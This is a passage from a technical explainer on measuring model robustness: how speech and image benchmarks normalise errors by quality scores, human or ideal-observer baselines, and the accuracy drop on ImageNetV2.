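Ratios of D are meaningful only if a D of zero means that a recording has lost no quality. But D is zero when the recording's score is two standard deviations better than the average of the scores being rescaled, and such a recording may still have lost some quality. A D of 2 therefore doesn't represent twice the loss of a D of 1, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention.

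If one scenario has a D of 25 and another has a D of 75, an extra error in the first counts three times as much as one in the second. If Speech Robust Bench had used a mean of 100 instead of 50, with the same standard deviation, the two divisors would be 75 and 125. An extra error in the first scenario would then count only 1.67 times as much, even though the recordings were the same.

This choice can reverse a ranking. In the next table, two imaginary systems face these two scenarios.

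| | Rise in WER, first scenario | Rise in WER, second scenario | Average NWERD, divisors 25 and 75 | Average NWERD, divisors 75 and 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System E | 4 points | 24 points | 24.0 | 12.3 |
| System F | 8 points | 15 points | 26.0 | 11.3 |

E wins with the original divisors, and F wins after 50 is added to both. Multiplying the standard deviation and the mean by the same factor would not affect the ranking, since every divisor would scale equally. The ranking depends on how many standard deviations the mean lies from zero, and nothing about speech requires that number to be two.

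The benchmark's actual divisors vary more than these, from 11.6 for a mild treble boost to 100.9 for the heaviest white noise. A point of extra error under the treble boost therefore counts 8.7 times as much as one under the noise. Adding 50 to both divisors would reduce the ratio to about 2.4.

The choice of zero also affects which scenario looks worse for a single system. With close microphones, Whisper's WER rises by 15.9 points in meetings and 21.6 points at dinner parties. The published divisors are 35.8 for meetings and 78.1 for dinner parties, which give normalised scores of about 44 and 28, so Whisper seems to handle meetings worse. Adding 100 to both divisors would give scores of 11.7 and 12.1, and dinner parties would again look worse.

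D can also change when the pool of recordings changes, because the rescaling uses the pool's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the average predicted rating is 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A recording rated 3.0 then has a D of 25. If the designers add noisier recordings and the average falls to 2.25, with the same standard deviation, that recording's D falls to 12.5 and errors on it count twice as much.

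Subtracting each degraded recording's rating from that of its clean version would give the scale a meaningful zero, indicating no predicted loss of quality. This would remove the arbitrary choice, but degradations that barely affected sound quality would bring back the small denominators that can dominate relative mCE.

### Canary on accented Spanish

Canary's result on accented Spanish shows how much one category can raise an average. Its WER is 3.2% on clean Spanish audiobooks and about 208% on accented speech, a rise of 205 points. Wrong and missing words cannot add up to more than 100% of the words spoken, so Canary must have added at least 108 words for every 100 that people said. Whisper's WER rises by only 2.0 points on the same recordings.

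The published NWERD of 699.9 implies a divisor of about 29. This NWERD contributes 100 of the 120.3 points in Canary's average over seven categories, and it puts Canary last of the six Spanish models in the main comparison. Without the accent category, Canary's average is 23.7 and it ranks second, behind Whisper at 12.8.

The division enlarges this failure but doesn't create it. The paper also lists unnormalised rises for every category except computer-generated speech. Canary's average rise across these six is about 44 points, still the worst of the six models. Accents account for 77% of its total rise, compared with 86% when the scores are normalised. Any plain average would therefore hide that Canary does well on most of the Spanish tests and fails badly on one. Shah and colleagues do say in their text that Canary is quite robust apart from accents.

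The divisor for accents is also low partly because Speech Robust Bench kept only accented recordings that DNSMOS rated at 3.4 or higher, to separate the effect of accent from that of noise. This is a sensible way to isolate accents, but it keeps the predicted loss of quality small. The benchmark then treats accented speech as an easy scenario because the recordings are clean, whether or not the accents are hard to transcribe.

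### Why adversarial audio keeps the plain score

The benchmark also includes *adversarial attacks*, which add noise designed to make a particular recogniser fail. One kind computes separate noise for each recording, and the other computes a single noise pattern to use on many recordings. Both limit how loud the noise can be relative to the speech.

Shah and colleagues report plain WERD for these attacks. The noise is different for each model, so the predicted loss of quality, and therefore the divisor, would differ too. Suppose attacks raise the WER of both E and F by 40 points, but D is 40 for the audio that fooled E and 80 for the audio that fooled F. Their normalised scores would be 100 and 50, so F would seem twice as robust even though both models' errors rose equally.

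Leaving out the division avoids this problem, but E and F still receive different audio, so the test is not a within-condition comparison. Only the attack method and loudness limit are the same. The undivided scores measure how much damage this kind of attack does to each model within that limit.

The models rank very differently under attacks designed for individual recordings. Wav2Vec 2.0 large, an older recogniser, has the worst average NWERD of the nine English models in the main comparison, at 42.4, but these attacks raise its WER by only 31.1 points, the smallest rise of the nine. They raise Whisper large's WER by 53.6 points and Canary's by 61.7.

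### Do the quality scores measure difficulty?

Even with a natural zero, D would adjust for difficulty only if worse sound meant harder transcription. The two programs often disagree about how bad a recording sounds, as their rescaled scores show:

| Scenario | DNSMOS score | PESQ score | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech slowed slightly | 17.6 | 85.7 | 50.7 |
| Computer-generated speech | 15.7 | 83.4 | 49.6 |
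| Mild treble boost | 19.4 | 2.4 | 11.6 |
| Heaviest white noise | 117.3 | 86.1 | 100.9 |

Slightly slowed speech sounds about as good as speech with a mild treble boost according to DNSMOS, but its PESQ score is 36 times as high. This is probably because PESQ compares two recordings moment by moment, and slowing one shifts its words out of alignment. *TokenSE* (2026), a paper on improving speech for people with cochlear implants, avoids PESQ for this reason and describes such measures as unreliable when the recordings are misaligned. The average of about 50 for slowed speech therefore combines a plausible score with one that mostly reflects timing.

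DNSMOS was trained to rank noise suppressors, and *Towards Real-Time Generative Speech Restoration with Flow-Matching* (2025) warns that it works less well on other kinds of damage. Speech Robust Bench uses it on echoes, pitch changes and other effects far from that purpose. *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025) also reports that, in a 2024 competition to clean up damaged speech, DNSMOS matched listeners' rankings less closely than most other measures did.

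*SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* (2026) reports that in another competition, some entries had unusually high scores on one version of DNSMOS but did not sound better to listeners. The organisers switched to a different version for the official results. Entrants could tune their systems to the score, which isn't possible with Speech Robust Bench's fixed recordings, but the finding still shows that predicted ratings can differ from listeners' judgements.

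Even if listeners' ratings were predicted perfectly, a larger problem would remain, because much of what makes speech hard to transcribe has nothing to do with sound quality. White noise, averaged over its four severities, has a D of about 80, and meetings recorded with distant microphones have a D of 84. If D measured difficulty, both should raise a typical recogniser's WER by about the same amount. But white noise on audiobook recordings raises Whisper's WER by 3.5 points and Canary's by 2.7, while the meetings raise them by 29.3 and 31.7. People in meetings interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished, and a rating of sound quality may not reflect how much harder that makes transcription.

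The effect of the same degradation can also vary greatly with the type of speech. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested seven recognisers in four languages and reported the rise in error for each condition without dividing it. In one test, they inserted short bursts of noise between stretches of speech, without removing any words. The average English WER rose by 2.5 points for speech read aloud and by 67.7 points for conversation. In Japanese, where they counted wrong characters instead of words, the rises were 5.0 and 118.9 points. No single divisor for this noise could fit both kinds of speech.

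### Measuring damage in images

Researchers can measure damage to images more directly, since they usually have the clean original. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, did this for COCO-Degradation, a benchmark for systems that locate objects in photographs. They applied each of 59 degradations from three existing collections to 5,000 photographs at five severity levels, and measured how much the images changed at each level.

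Becker and colleagues used three measures of how much the images changed. PSNR, in decibels, compares the images pixel by pixel, and a lower value means more change. SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from the images. They report one minus SSIM, so a higher value means more change, as it does for LPIPS.

The same severity level differed greatly in strength between collections. Two of them include "Gaussian blur". At level 1, the version in the style of ImageNet-C has a PSNR of 27.5 decibels, while the other has no measurable effect. One collection's "impulse noise" has no measurable effect even at level 5, where the other's reduces PSNR to 10.4 decibels. A system described as "robust to impulse noise at severity 5" could therefore have been tested on badly damaged images or on images that hardly changed.

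Levels can even be out of order within one degradation. In the ImageNet-C style version of elastic distortion, which warps the image, levels 1 and 2 change the image more than levels 3 to 5, as measured by both PSNR and SSIM.

Replacing severity levels with measured damage does not settle which degradation is stronger, because the measures disagree. These are the figures for four of the ImageNet-C style degradations at level 5:

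| Degradation | PSNR | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 10.6 | 0.067 | 0.664 |
| Fog | 11.8 | 0.207 | 0.404 |
| Defocus blur | 20.7 | 0.031 | 0.534 |
| JPEG compression | 24.4 | 0.021 | 0.416 |

Fog degrades images about three times as much as Gaussian noise does when measured by SSIM, but noise degrades them more when measured by LPIPS. If a benchmark divided errors by one of these measures, the choice of measure would determine whether an error in fog counted for less or more than an error in noise.

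Greater measured damage also doesn't reliably mean more errors. By PSNR, brightening changes the photographs more than Gaussian noise does at all five levels. Yet on ImageNet-C, AlexNet and ResNet-50 both misclassify far fewer brightened images than images with Gaussian noise. The PSNR figures come from a different set of photographs, but the gap in errors is large. Brightening alters almost every pixel but leaves most outlines visible, so an object can still be easy to recognise in an image with a poor PSNR score.

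Becker and colleagues use their measurements to record how strong each distortion is. They do not use them as divisors, and they explicitly decline to treat them as a proxy for task difficulty. They also note that errors can rise for another reason: elastic distortion moves objects, but the benchmark's answer key still gives their old positions, so a system that correctly locates a moved object can lose marks.

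### Mild blur and large failures

*VLM-RobustBench* provides evidence on how severity relates to errors on image questions. It covers 42 degradations at three severities each, plus seven simple changes such as turning the image upside down, for 133 conditions in total. The main comparison includes nine models, tested on MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the images, and MMMU-Pro, whose questions depend more on reasoning.

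On MMBench, mild glass blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, reduces accuracy by an average of 8.1 points. The heaviest JPEG compression reduces it by less than one point on average for models in the Qwen and InternVL families. The largest losses come from resampling and geometric distortion. Heavy upsampling, which enlarges the image by interpolation, lowers individual models' accuracy by 26 to 34 points, and heavy elastic distortion lowers it by 23 to 29.

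Glass blur also tends to do less harm as its severity increases. For the InternVL models, the average loss falls from 9.8 points at the mildest setting to 7.1 at the strongest. Across all models and degradations, accuracy does not follow the severity order in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. These percentages probably exaggerate the problem, because they count reversals of any size. The tests use 869 and 532 questions, so a single question can cause a reversal of 0.1 or 0.2 points. The 8-point loss from mild glass blur is much too large to explain this way.

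A large drop in score does not show that an image has become harder by losing information. Turning images upside down lowers MMBench scores by an average of 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 degradations cause at their highest severity. Yet flipping removes no information, since a system could turn the image back. Most flipped images would still score as badly damaged on PSNR, because their pixels no longer line up with the originals. Some of the drop may come from errors in the answer key, as with elastic distortion. If a question asks what is at the top of the picture, flipping may change the correct answer. Apart from such questions, the drop is better evidence that the models are fragile than that the task is harder.

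*VLM-RobustBench* also uses a divisor with a meaningful zero. It divides each drop in accuracy by the model's *visual gain*, which is its accuracy with the clean image minus its accuracy with no image. A score of 100% means that the degradation has removed the whole benefit of having the image. The average gain is 46.7 points on MMBench but 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so small drops can produce large scores on MMMU-Pro. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B gains 7.1 points from the images in MMMU-Pro and loses 7.4 under heavy elastic distortion, which gives a score of 104%. Dividing by visual gain adjusts for how much a model relies on images, but not for how much harder one condition is than another, because the gain is the same for all 133 conditions.

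## Degraded images: using people and ideal observers as the reference

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS measure how much an image has changed, but not whether anyone could still recognise what is in it. A loss of accuracy counts against a model only to the extent that the image still contains the information needed for the right answer. One way to check this is to give people the same task. If people can name the animal in a noisy photograph, that information is still there, and a model that fails has missed it. For simple artificial images, researchers can instead calculate the best possible performance, which is that of an *ideal observer*.

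### The 2017 noise experiment

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested people and three neural networks on the same kinds of degraded photographs. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds and a noise pattern for another 200, then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. The noise pattern limits feedback processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Five people, including one author, took part in the noise experiment, and each saw 1,280 images across eight noise levels.

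| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with mild noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 45.9 points |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 47.7 points |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 50.7 points |
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5.4 points |

People's accuracy on the noisy images limits how much of VGG-16's drop in accuracy can be attributed to the task becoming harder. People got 24.9% of these images wrong so, leaving sampling error aside, the best attainable error was no higher than that. VGG-16 got 56.0% wrong, so at least 31 points of its error were avoidable. Its total error on clean images was only 10%, so its avoidable error rose by at least 21 points.

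VGG-16 also did better than people on clean images and worse on noisy ones, so no change of scale can make their drops in performance equal. GoogLeNet shows the same pattern, but its 1.2-point lead on clean images is too small to rely on when each person saw only 160 images per noise level.

The experiment drew different images for each participant, so it compares people and networks within a condition but not on individual images. It also gave an early sign that human accuracy is not an upper bound on network accuracy. When Geirhos and colleagues reduced image contrast to 1%, people performed at chance, about 6%, while VGG-16 got 17.5% right.

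### Newer models often do better than people

The three networks date from 2012 to 2015, and people no longer lead on noisy images. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. Models were more accurate than people on 12 of the sets, including those with noise and reduced contrast. People were still more accurate on the other five: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images, and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, report an average accuracy of 78% on these sets for one OpenCLIP model and note that models now outperform people on some corruptions.

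For LAION-C, Li and colleagues also tested 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to view each image. The table compares their scores with the highest model score for each distortion, which does not always come from the same model.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitches | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
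| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

People find the checkerboard condition hard, but a model got 98.6% of those images right, so they still contained nearly all the information needed for the task. A benchmark that used human accuracy to excuse model errors would excuse far too many there.

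Human accuracy can be too low a standard even where people beat the models. At the heaviest setting of vertical lines, people outperformed every model tested. But when Li and colleagues trained one of those models further on distorted images, its accuracy at that setting rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so both the people and the original models had left much of the information in the images unused.

The remaining information may not come from the object itself. At the highest level, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models get the answer from the visible background. The background can lower the best attainable error because a fish, for example, is more likely than a chair to be surrounded by water. However, someone who wants a system to recognise the object may not want to credit answers based on the background.

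Models that answer questions about images can also keep giving the right answer without using the detail that blur removes. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy on questions about which objects are present fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur. But many answers stayed the same at all seven blur levels, and 93.3% of these were correct, even though the strongest blur made object outlines indistinguishable. High accuracy under blur is therefore weak evidence of robust vision unless a test also shows that the answers depend on the image.

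### Human results depend on the test

The people in these studies faced restrictions that the models did not. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues wrote that human accuracy might be higher with more than 200 milliseconds of viewing time. One reason, according to Wolff and colleagues, is that human vision is less sensitive to fine detail at short exposures, so a brief view acts somewhat like a blur filter. When they blurred the images before giving them to the OpenCLIP model, it and people made errors on the same images more often, with agreement rising from 0.28 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

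Instructions and scoring can also affect the human baseline. In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues told participants to guess when unsure and counted a missing click as an error, though this affected only 1.2% of trials. Li and colleagues paid a bonus for high accuracy. A human baseline can therefore change with the participants or the procedure, even when the images stay the same.

The choice of test images can favour people or machines too. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a 2016 experiment that cropped or shrank images step by step until more than half the participants failed to recognise the object. The final step reduced accuracy by an average of 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for algorithms. When later researchers used a machine to select the crops, the network's accuracy dropped more than people's. The 2016 procedure had looked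 for the step at which people fail, so the large human drop was partly a result of how the images were selected.

### Human accuracy as a scale of difficulty

Despite these problems, human accuracy can put different distortions on one scale. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, did this for 65 conditions from the 2021 experiments, with four participants in each. Their score for a condition is

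score = (average log-odds on distorted images − average log-odds on undistorted images) ÷ standard deviation on undistorted images

where the standard deviation describes how much participants' log-odds vary. Suppose the average is 2.94 on undistorted images, equivalent to 95% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A distortion that lowers the average to 1.39, or 80% accuracy, scores (1.39 − 2.94) ÷ 0.5 = −3.1. One that lowers it to 0.41, or 60%, scores −5.1. The divisor is the same for every condition, so the order of the conditions depends only on people's log-odds.

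Xu and colleagues use this score to sort conditions into four groups of similar difficulty, and then compare models within each group. People were at chance in the hardest group. Sorting by the score, instead of dividing models' errors by it, avoids the problem of small denominators. Which of two families of networks made the more human-like errors depended on the group, and a single average would have hidden this.

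One objection to ImageNet-C is that it depends on one reference model, but a human scale also depends on the peculiarities of human vision, as the checkerboard images show. A human scale is most useful when human performance is itself the standard, for example when a model will take over a task that people now do.

### Visually continuous corruption robustness

The same setting of a corruption can affect two images differently. Extra brightness makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph and easier to see in a dark one. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, therefore measure the damage to each image separately. They use *visual information fidelity* (VIF), which estimates how much information human vision could extract from the altered image, as a fraction of what it could extract from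 the original. The visual change is

v = max(0, 1 − VIF)

so 0 means no loss and 1 means that all the visual information has gone. An alteration that improves the image has a VIF above 1 and counts as no change.

Shen and colleagues draw the strength of each corruption at random from its whole range instead of using five fixed severity levels. They calculate v, the degree of visual change, for every image, sort the images into 40 equal intervals of v, and find the accuracy in each interval. They then fit a smooth curve that can only fall as v rises. The area under this curve is the average accuracy a model would have if every value of v were equally common.

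They draw one curve for people and one for each model, and calculate two indices:

human-relative index = 1 − (area by which people lead ÷ area under the human curve)

superiority index = area by which the model leads ÷ area under the model's curve

Suppose people are right 90% of the time up to v = 0.8 and 40% of the time beyond it, while a model is right 80% and 50% of the time. The area under the human curve is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.80. The human curve is above the model's up to v = 0.8, and the area between them there is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the human-relative index is 1 − 0.08/0.80 = 0.90. The area under the model's curve is 0.74, and the area where it is above the human curve is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the model's superiority index is 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03. Reporting the two indices separately prevents the model's advantage on badly damaged images from offsetting its lower accuracy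 on the others.

The sizes of the indices still depend on how VIF spaces the images. If another quality measure ranked the images in the same order but gave the badly damaged ones half the scale, the superiority index in this example would rise from 0.03 to 0.08. This would not change whether a model is ahead of people at a given degree of damage, so the curves are safer evidence than the indices.

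Shen and colleagues tested 7,718 people, recruited online, and 21 models on 14 corruptions, again with a viewing time of 200 milliseconds. No model matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. Under one kind of noise, the three best models outperformed people only when v exceeded 0.85.

They conclude that the gap between people and models is larger than the 2021 experiments suggested, because fixed severity levels miss part of the range. ImageNet-C's images with Gaussian noise cover 44% of the possible values of v and include almost none below 0.5, while the new test set covers 87%. Differences in coverage can change how models compare. Two versions of a network called NoisyMix have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one is clearly better over the full range. Coverage may not explain all of the disagreement with the 2021 results,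 since the participants, corruptions and models also differed. The newest of the 21 models dates from 2023, so the study does not show how current models compare with people.

### People and models can find different conditions hard

Shen and colleagues found that four kinds of noise affected people in much the same way, while most models coped better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. For the benchmark *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) showed 18 vision-language models distorted images and asked them to choose each image's distortion and severity level from four options. A stronger distortion can make this task easier because the distortion is what the model has to recognise. Three annotators with experience in imaging answered 256 of the 13,500 questions, and their majority vote was right 62% of the time at the mildest level and 77% at the strongest.

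Overall, the majority vote was right 65.7% of the time, against 61.9% for the best model, Qwen3.5 27B. The averages for some types of distortion are much further apart:

| Distortion | People's majority vote | Average of 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, either direction | 16 of 16 | 60% |
| Gaussian blur | 7 of 7 | 67% |
| Artefacts from noise removal | 5 of 6 | 26% |
| Impulse noise | 3 of 6 | 66% |

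Noise removal was the hardest of the 27 distortions for models to identify, though it was one of the easier ones for people. People got only half of the impulse noise questions right, though that distortion was among the easiest for models.

These human counts are very small. For impulse noise, three correct answers out of six are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 12% and 88%, so the result may be chance. The rotation result is firmer, because if people's true accuracy were 60%, they would get 16 out of 16 right about once in 3,500 attempts. The comparison also somewhat favors people, because a majority vote tends to beat a single annotator and Goyal and colleagues left out images on which no two annotators agreed. Single annotators averaged 60.2% accuracy, slightly below the best model.

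The table also shows a problem with dividing each model's errors by people's. People made no errors on rotation or Gaussian blur, so the resulting score would be undefined for both.

### Ideal observers and efficiency

An ideal observer knows the exact statistics of the signal and the noise and always chooses the most probable answer given the data. Its error rate is the lowest attainable, so it provides an upper bound on accuracy, which human performance does not.

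In tasks where a pattern is either present or absent, researchers usually measure performance by *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the observer answers "present" when the pattern is there, and the false-alarm rate is how often it does so when the pattern is absent. The function z converts each proportion into standard deviations along the normal curve. A d′ of zero means chance performance. The *efficiency* of a system is

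efficiency = (d′ of the system ÷ d′ of the ideal observer)²

The ratio is squared because the ideal observer's d′ grows with the square root of the amount of light. An efficiency of 0.5 therefore means the ideal observer could match the system's performance with half as much light.

Suppose a camera's single pixel collects 100 photons on average when a pattern is absent and 121 when it is present. The variance of a photon count equals its mean, so the ideal d′ is approximately (121 − 100) ÷ √110.5 = 2.0. With a quarter of the light, the averages are 25 and 30.25, and the ideal d′ falls to 1.0. The next table compares two imaginary systems with the ideal observer, assuming that the pattern is present half the time and that none of the three is biased toward either answer.

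| | Accuracy, full light | d′ | Efficiency | Accuracy, quarter light | d′ | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 84% | 2.0 | 1.00 | 69% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| System G | 79% | 1.6 | 0.64 | 66% | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| System H | 79% | 1.6 | 0.64 | 58% | 0.4 | 0.16 |

G's accuracy falls by 13 points, but its efficiency does not change, so the lost light accounts for the whole drop. H's accuracy falls by 21 points and its efficiency by three quarters, so it makes worse use of the light that remains.

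A change in efficiency does not necessarily mean that the system has changed. Suppose a system adds its own random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the image noise has the same standard deviation, it accounts for half of the total variance, and the efficiency is 0.5. If the standard deviation of the image noise rises to 3, the efficiency rises to 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9, because the system's own noise is now only a tenth of the total variance.

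Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity*, calculated the ideal observer's performance exactly for patterns in simulated camera images, where photon noise was the only noise. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect each pattern and measured its sensitivity as 1 divided by the contrast at which it reached a d′ of 1.5. The network's sensitivity was only 2.9% below the ideal on average for regular stripes, and 5.9% below for faces.

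The network did worse on textures. For one repetitive texture, its sensitivity was 861 and the ideal observer's was 1,213. Squaring the ratio, 0.71, gives an efficiency of about 0.50. For irregular textures, the ideal observer was about three times as sensitive as the network, which puts the network's efficiency near 0.11. The network's sensitivity alone would not show whether the irregular textures were harder to detect, but the comparison with the ideal observer shows that the network did not use most of the available information.

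Reith and Wandell could calculate the ideal observer's performance because they had created the patterns and the noise themselves. Nobody knows the corresponding probabilities for natural images, so researchers can only set lower limits on the best possible performance. Any score above chance, whether from people, an ordinary model or a model trained on the distortion, shows that the degraded images still contain enough information to reach that score.

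### Weighing a degraded image against text

An ideal can also serve as the standard for one step of a task. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) tested how four open vision-language models combine an image with a retrieved document when either may be unreliable. All four were right at least 92% of the time with a clear image and a correct document. Their accuracy fell to between 41% and 60% with a blurred or cropped image, added misleading documents, or a document that contradicted the image.

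Some of those errors may be reasonable. If an image is almost unreadable and a document clearly states that it shows a truck, "truck" is a sensible answer even when the document is wrong. Accuracy does not distinguish this error from one made by ignoring a clear image.

An ideal observer with two independent sources of evidence adds their log-odds. Suppose a model that starts with no preference favours "bus" by 4 to 1 from the image alone, and "truck" by 3.5 to 1 from the document alone. The log-odds are 1.39 for "bus" and 1.25 for "truck", so the ideal answer is "bus", by a narrow margin. Basavaraj and Chandel measured each model's log-odds with the image alone, with the document alone, with both and with neither. They subtracted the preference each model had with neither, then estimated how much weight it gave to each source, where the ideal weight is 1 for both.

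| Model | Weight of image | Weight of text | Accuracy under stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 60% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.75 | 0.70 | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 49% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 41% |

With LLaVA-1.6's weights, the evidence in the example becomes 0.87 for "bus" and 0.98 for "truck", so the answer changes to "truck". That error comes from the weighting, since the model's own evidence was stronger for "bus".

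The ideal weights in this study are based on what each model extracted from the image, which may be less than the image contained. A model that extracts almost nothing from a slightly blurred photograph, and then sensibly relies on the document, would match the ideal perfectly. Basavaraj and Chandel tested no people on these questions, so their results cannot show how much of the models' difficulty with the blurred images would be shared by people.

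## ImageNetV2: comparing a model with the accuracy expected of it

Besides people and ideal observers, a large group of existing models can serve as the reference. If ordinary models that get 80% of the original images right usually get about 71% of a harder set right, a new model that gets 80% of the originals right should also get about 71% of the harder set right. Only a higher or lower score suggests that it is unusually robust or fragile. The method came from an attempt to rebuild the ImageNet test set.

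### Rebuilding the test set

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years, so high scores might have reflected those images more than general ability. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Like the originals, the new photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and they were uploaded at around the same time. Recht and colleagues also followed ImageNet's creators in hiring workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to verify the labels. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class, such as "goldfish". The share of workers who select an image is its *selection frequency*. For each class, Recht and colleagues chose ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of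 the originals. The new test set, ImageNetV2, contains 10,000 photographs, none of them artificially degraded.

Every model scored about 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs. The table's last column converts the published accuracies into log-odds.

| Model | Original accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy | Absolute drop | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 points | 0.53 |
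| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points | 0.50 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 points | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points | 0.58 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points | 0.62 |

Chance cannot explain drops this large, since a test of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point. Overfitting to the old test images is also unlikely to be the main cause. If it explained the newer models' gains, their lead over older models would have shrunk on the new images, but each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.11 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, though they could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new images by about the same amount.

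In the table, the comparison again depends on the scale. PNASNet has a smaller absolute drop in accuracy than AlexNet but a larger drop in log-odds, so the newer network looks more robust on the first scale and less robust on the second.

### How the choice of images changed the drop

Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs and checked the labels in all three by hand.

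| How they chose ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original images (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The same models therefore lose 12 points or gain 2, depending on how strictly the workers' votes filtered the images. This range roughly equals the gap between the best and worst networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and networks of similar accuracy.

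The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so ImageNetV2 should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the discrepancy to noise in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so some images got a high frequency by luck. Luck mattered more among the new candidates, because ImageNet's creators had already filtered out most poor examples from the original set. Engstrom and colleagues compare this with matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that came up heads each time, the two piles have identical records, but the fair coins will still land tails about half the time on later flips.

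When 40 new workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how models would have scored if the true frequencies had matched. The mismatch accounts for 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained. Other corrections leave more of the drop unexplained. Using the new frequencies directly leaves 5.7 points, and a standard method for reducing statistical bias leaves 4.6.

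Most of the drop thus comes from images that fewer people pick out as examples of their class, but it may still be avoidable. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people classified the original and new images about equally well. Both findings can be true because a worker scanning a grid may skip an image that a careful person would label correctly. Selection frequency predicts which images models are likely to misclassify, but it does not measure the lowest error they could achieve.

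### Why the models fall along a line

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's new accuracy against its original accuracy, the points lay close to a straight line. They offer a simple account of how this could happen, without presenting it as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the model is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

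accuracy on the test set = Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

Inverting Φ converts accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. That number is (s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1), which increases linearly with skill. A model has the same skill on both test sets, so on this scale its accuracy on one set is a linear function of its accuracy on the other. If difficulty varies equally in both sets, the slope is 1, and a harder set lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount on this scale.

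Suppose σ is 1 in both sets and the average difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. Accuracy falls from 85.6% to 76.0% for a model with skill 1.5, and from 63.8% to 50.0% for one with skill 0.5. The weaker model loses about 14 points and the stronger one about 10, although the images became harder by the same amount for both.

Log-odds have nearly the same shape as the normal curve over most of the range, so converting accuracies to log-odds also straightens the trend. A log-odds line through AlexNet and ResNet-152 predicts 25.8% for Fisher vectors and 72.8% for PNASNet on ImageNetV2, close to the actual 24.1% and 72.2%. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to unconverted accuracies predicts only 18.8% for Fisher vectors, which would make the weakest method in the table seem 5 points more robust than expected.

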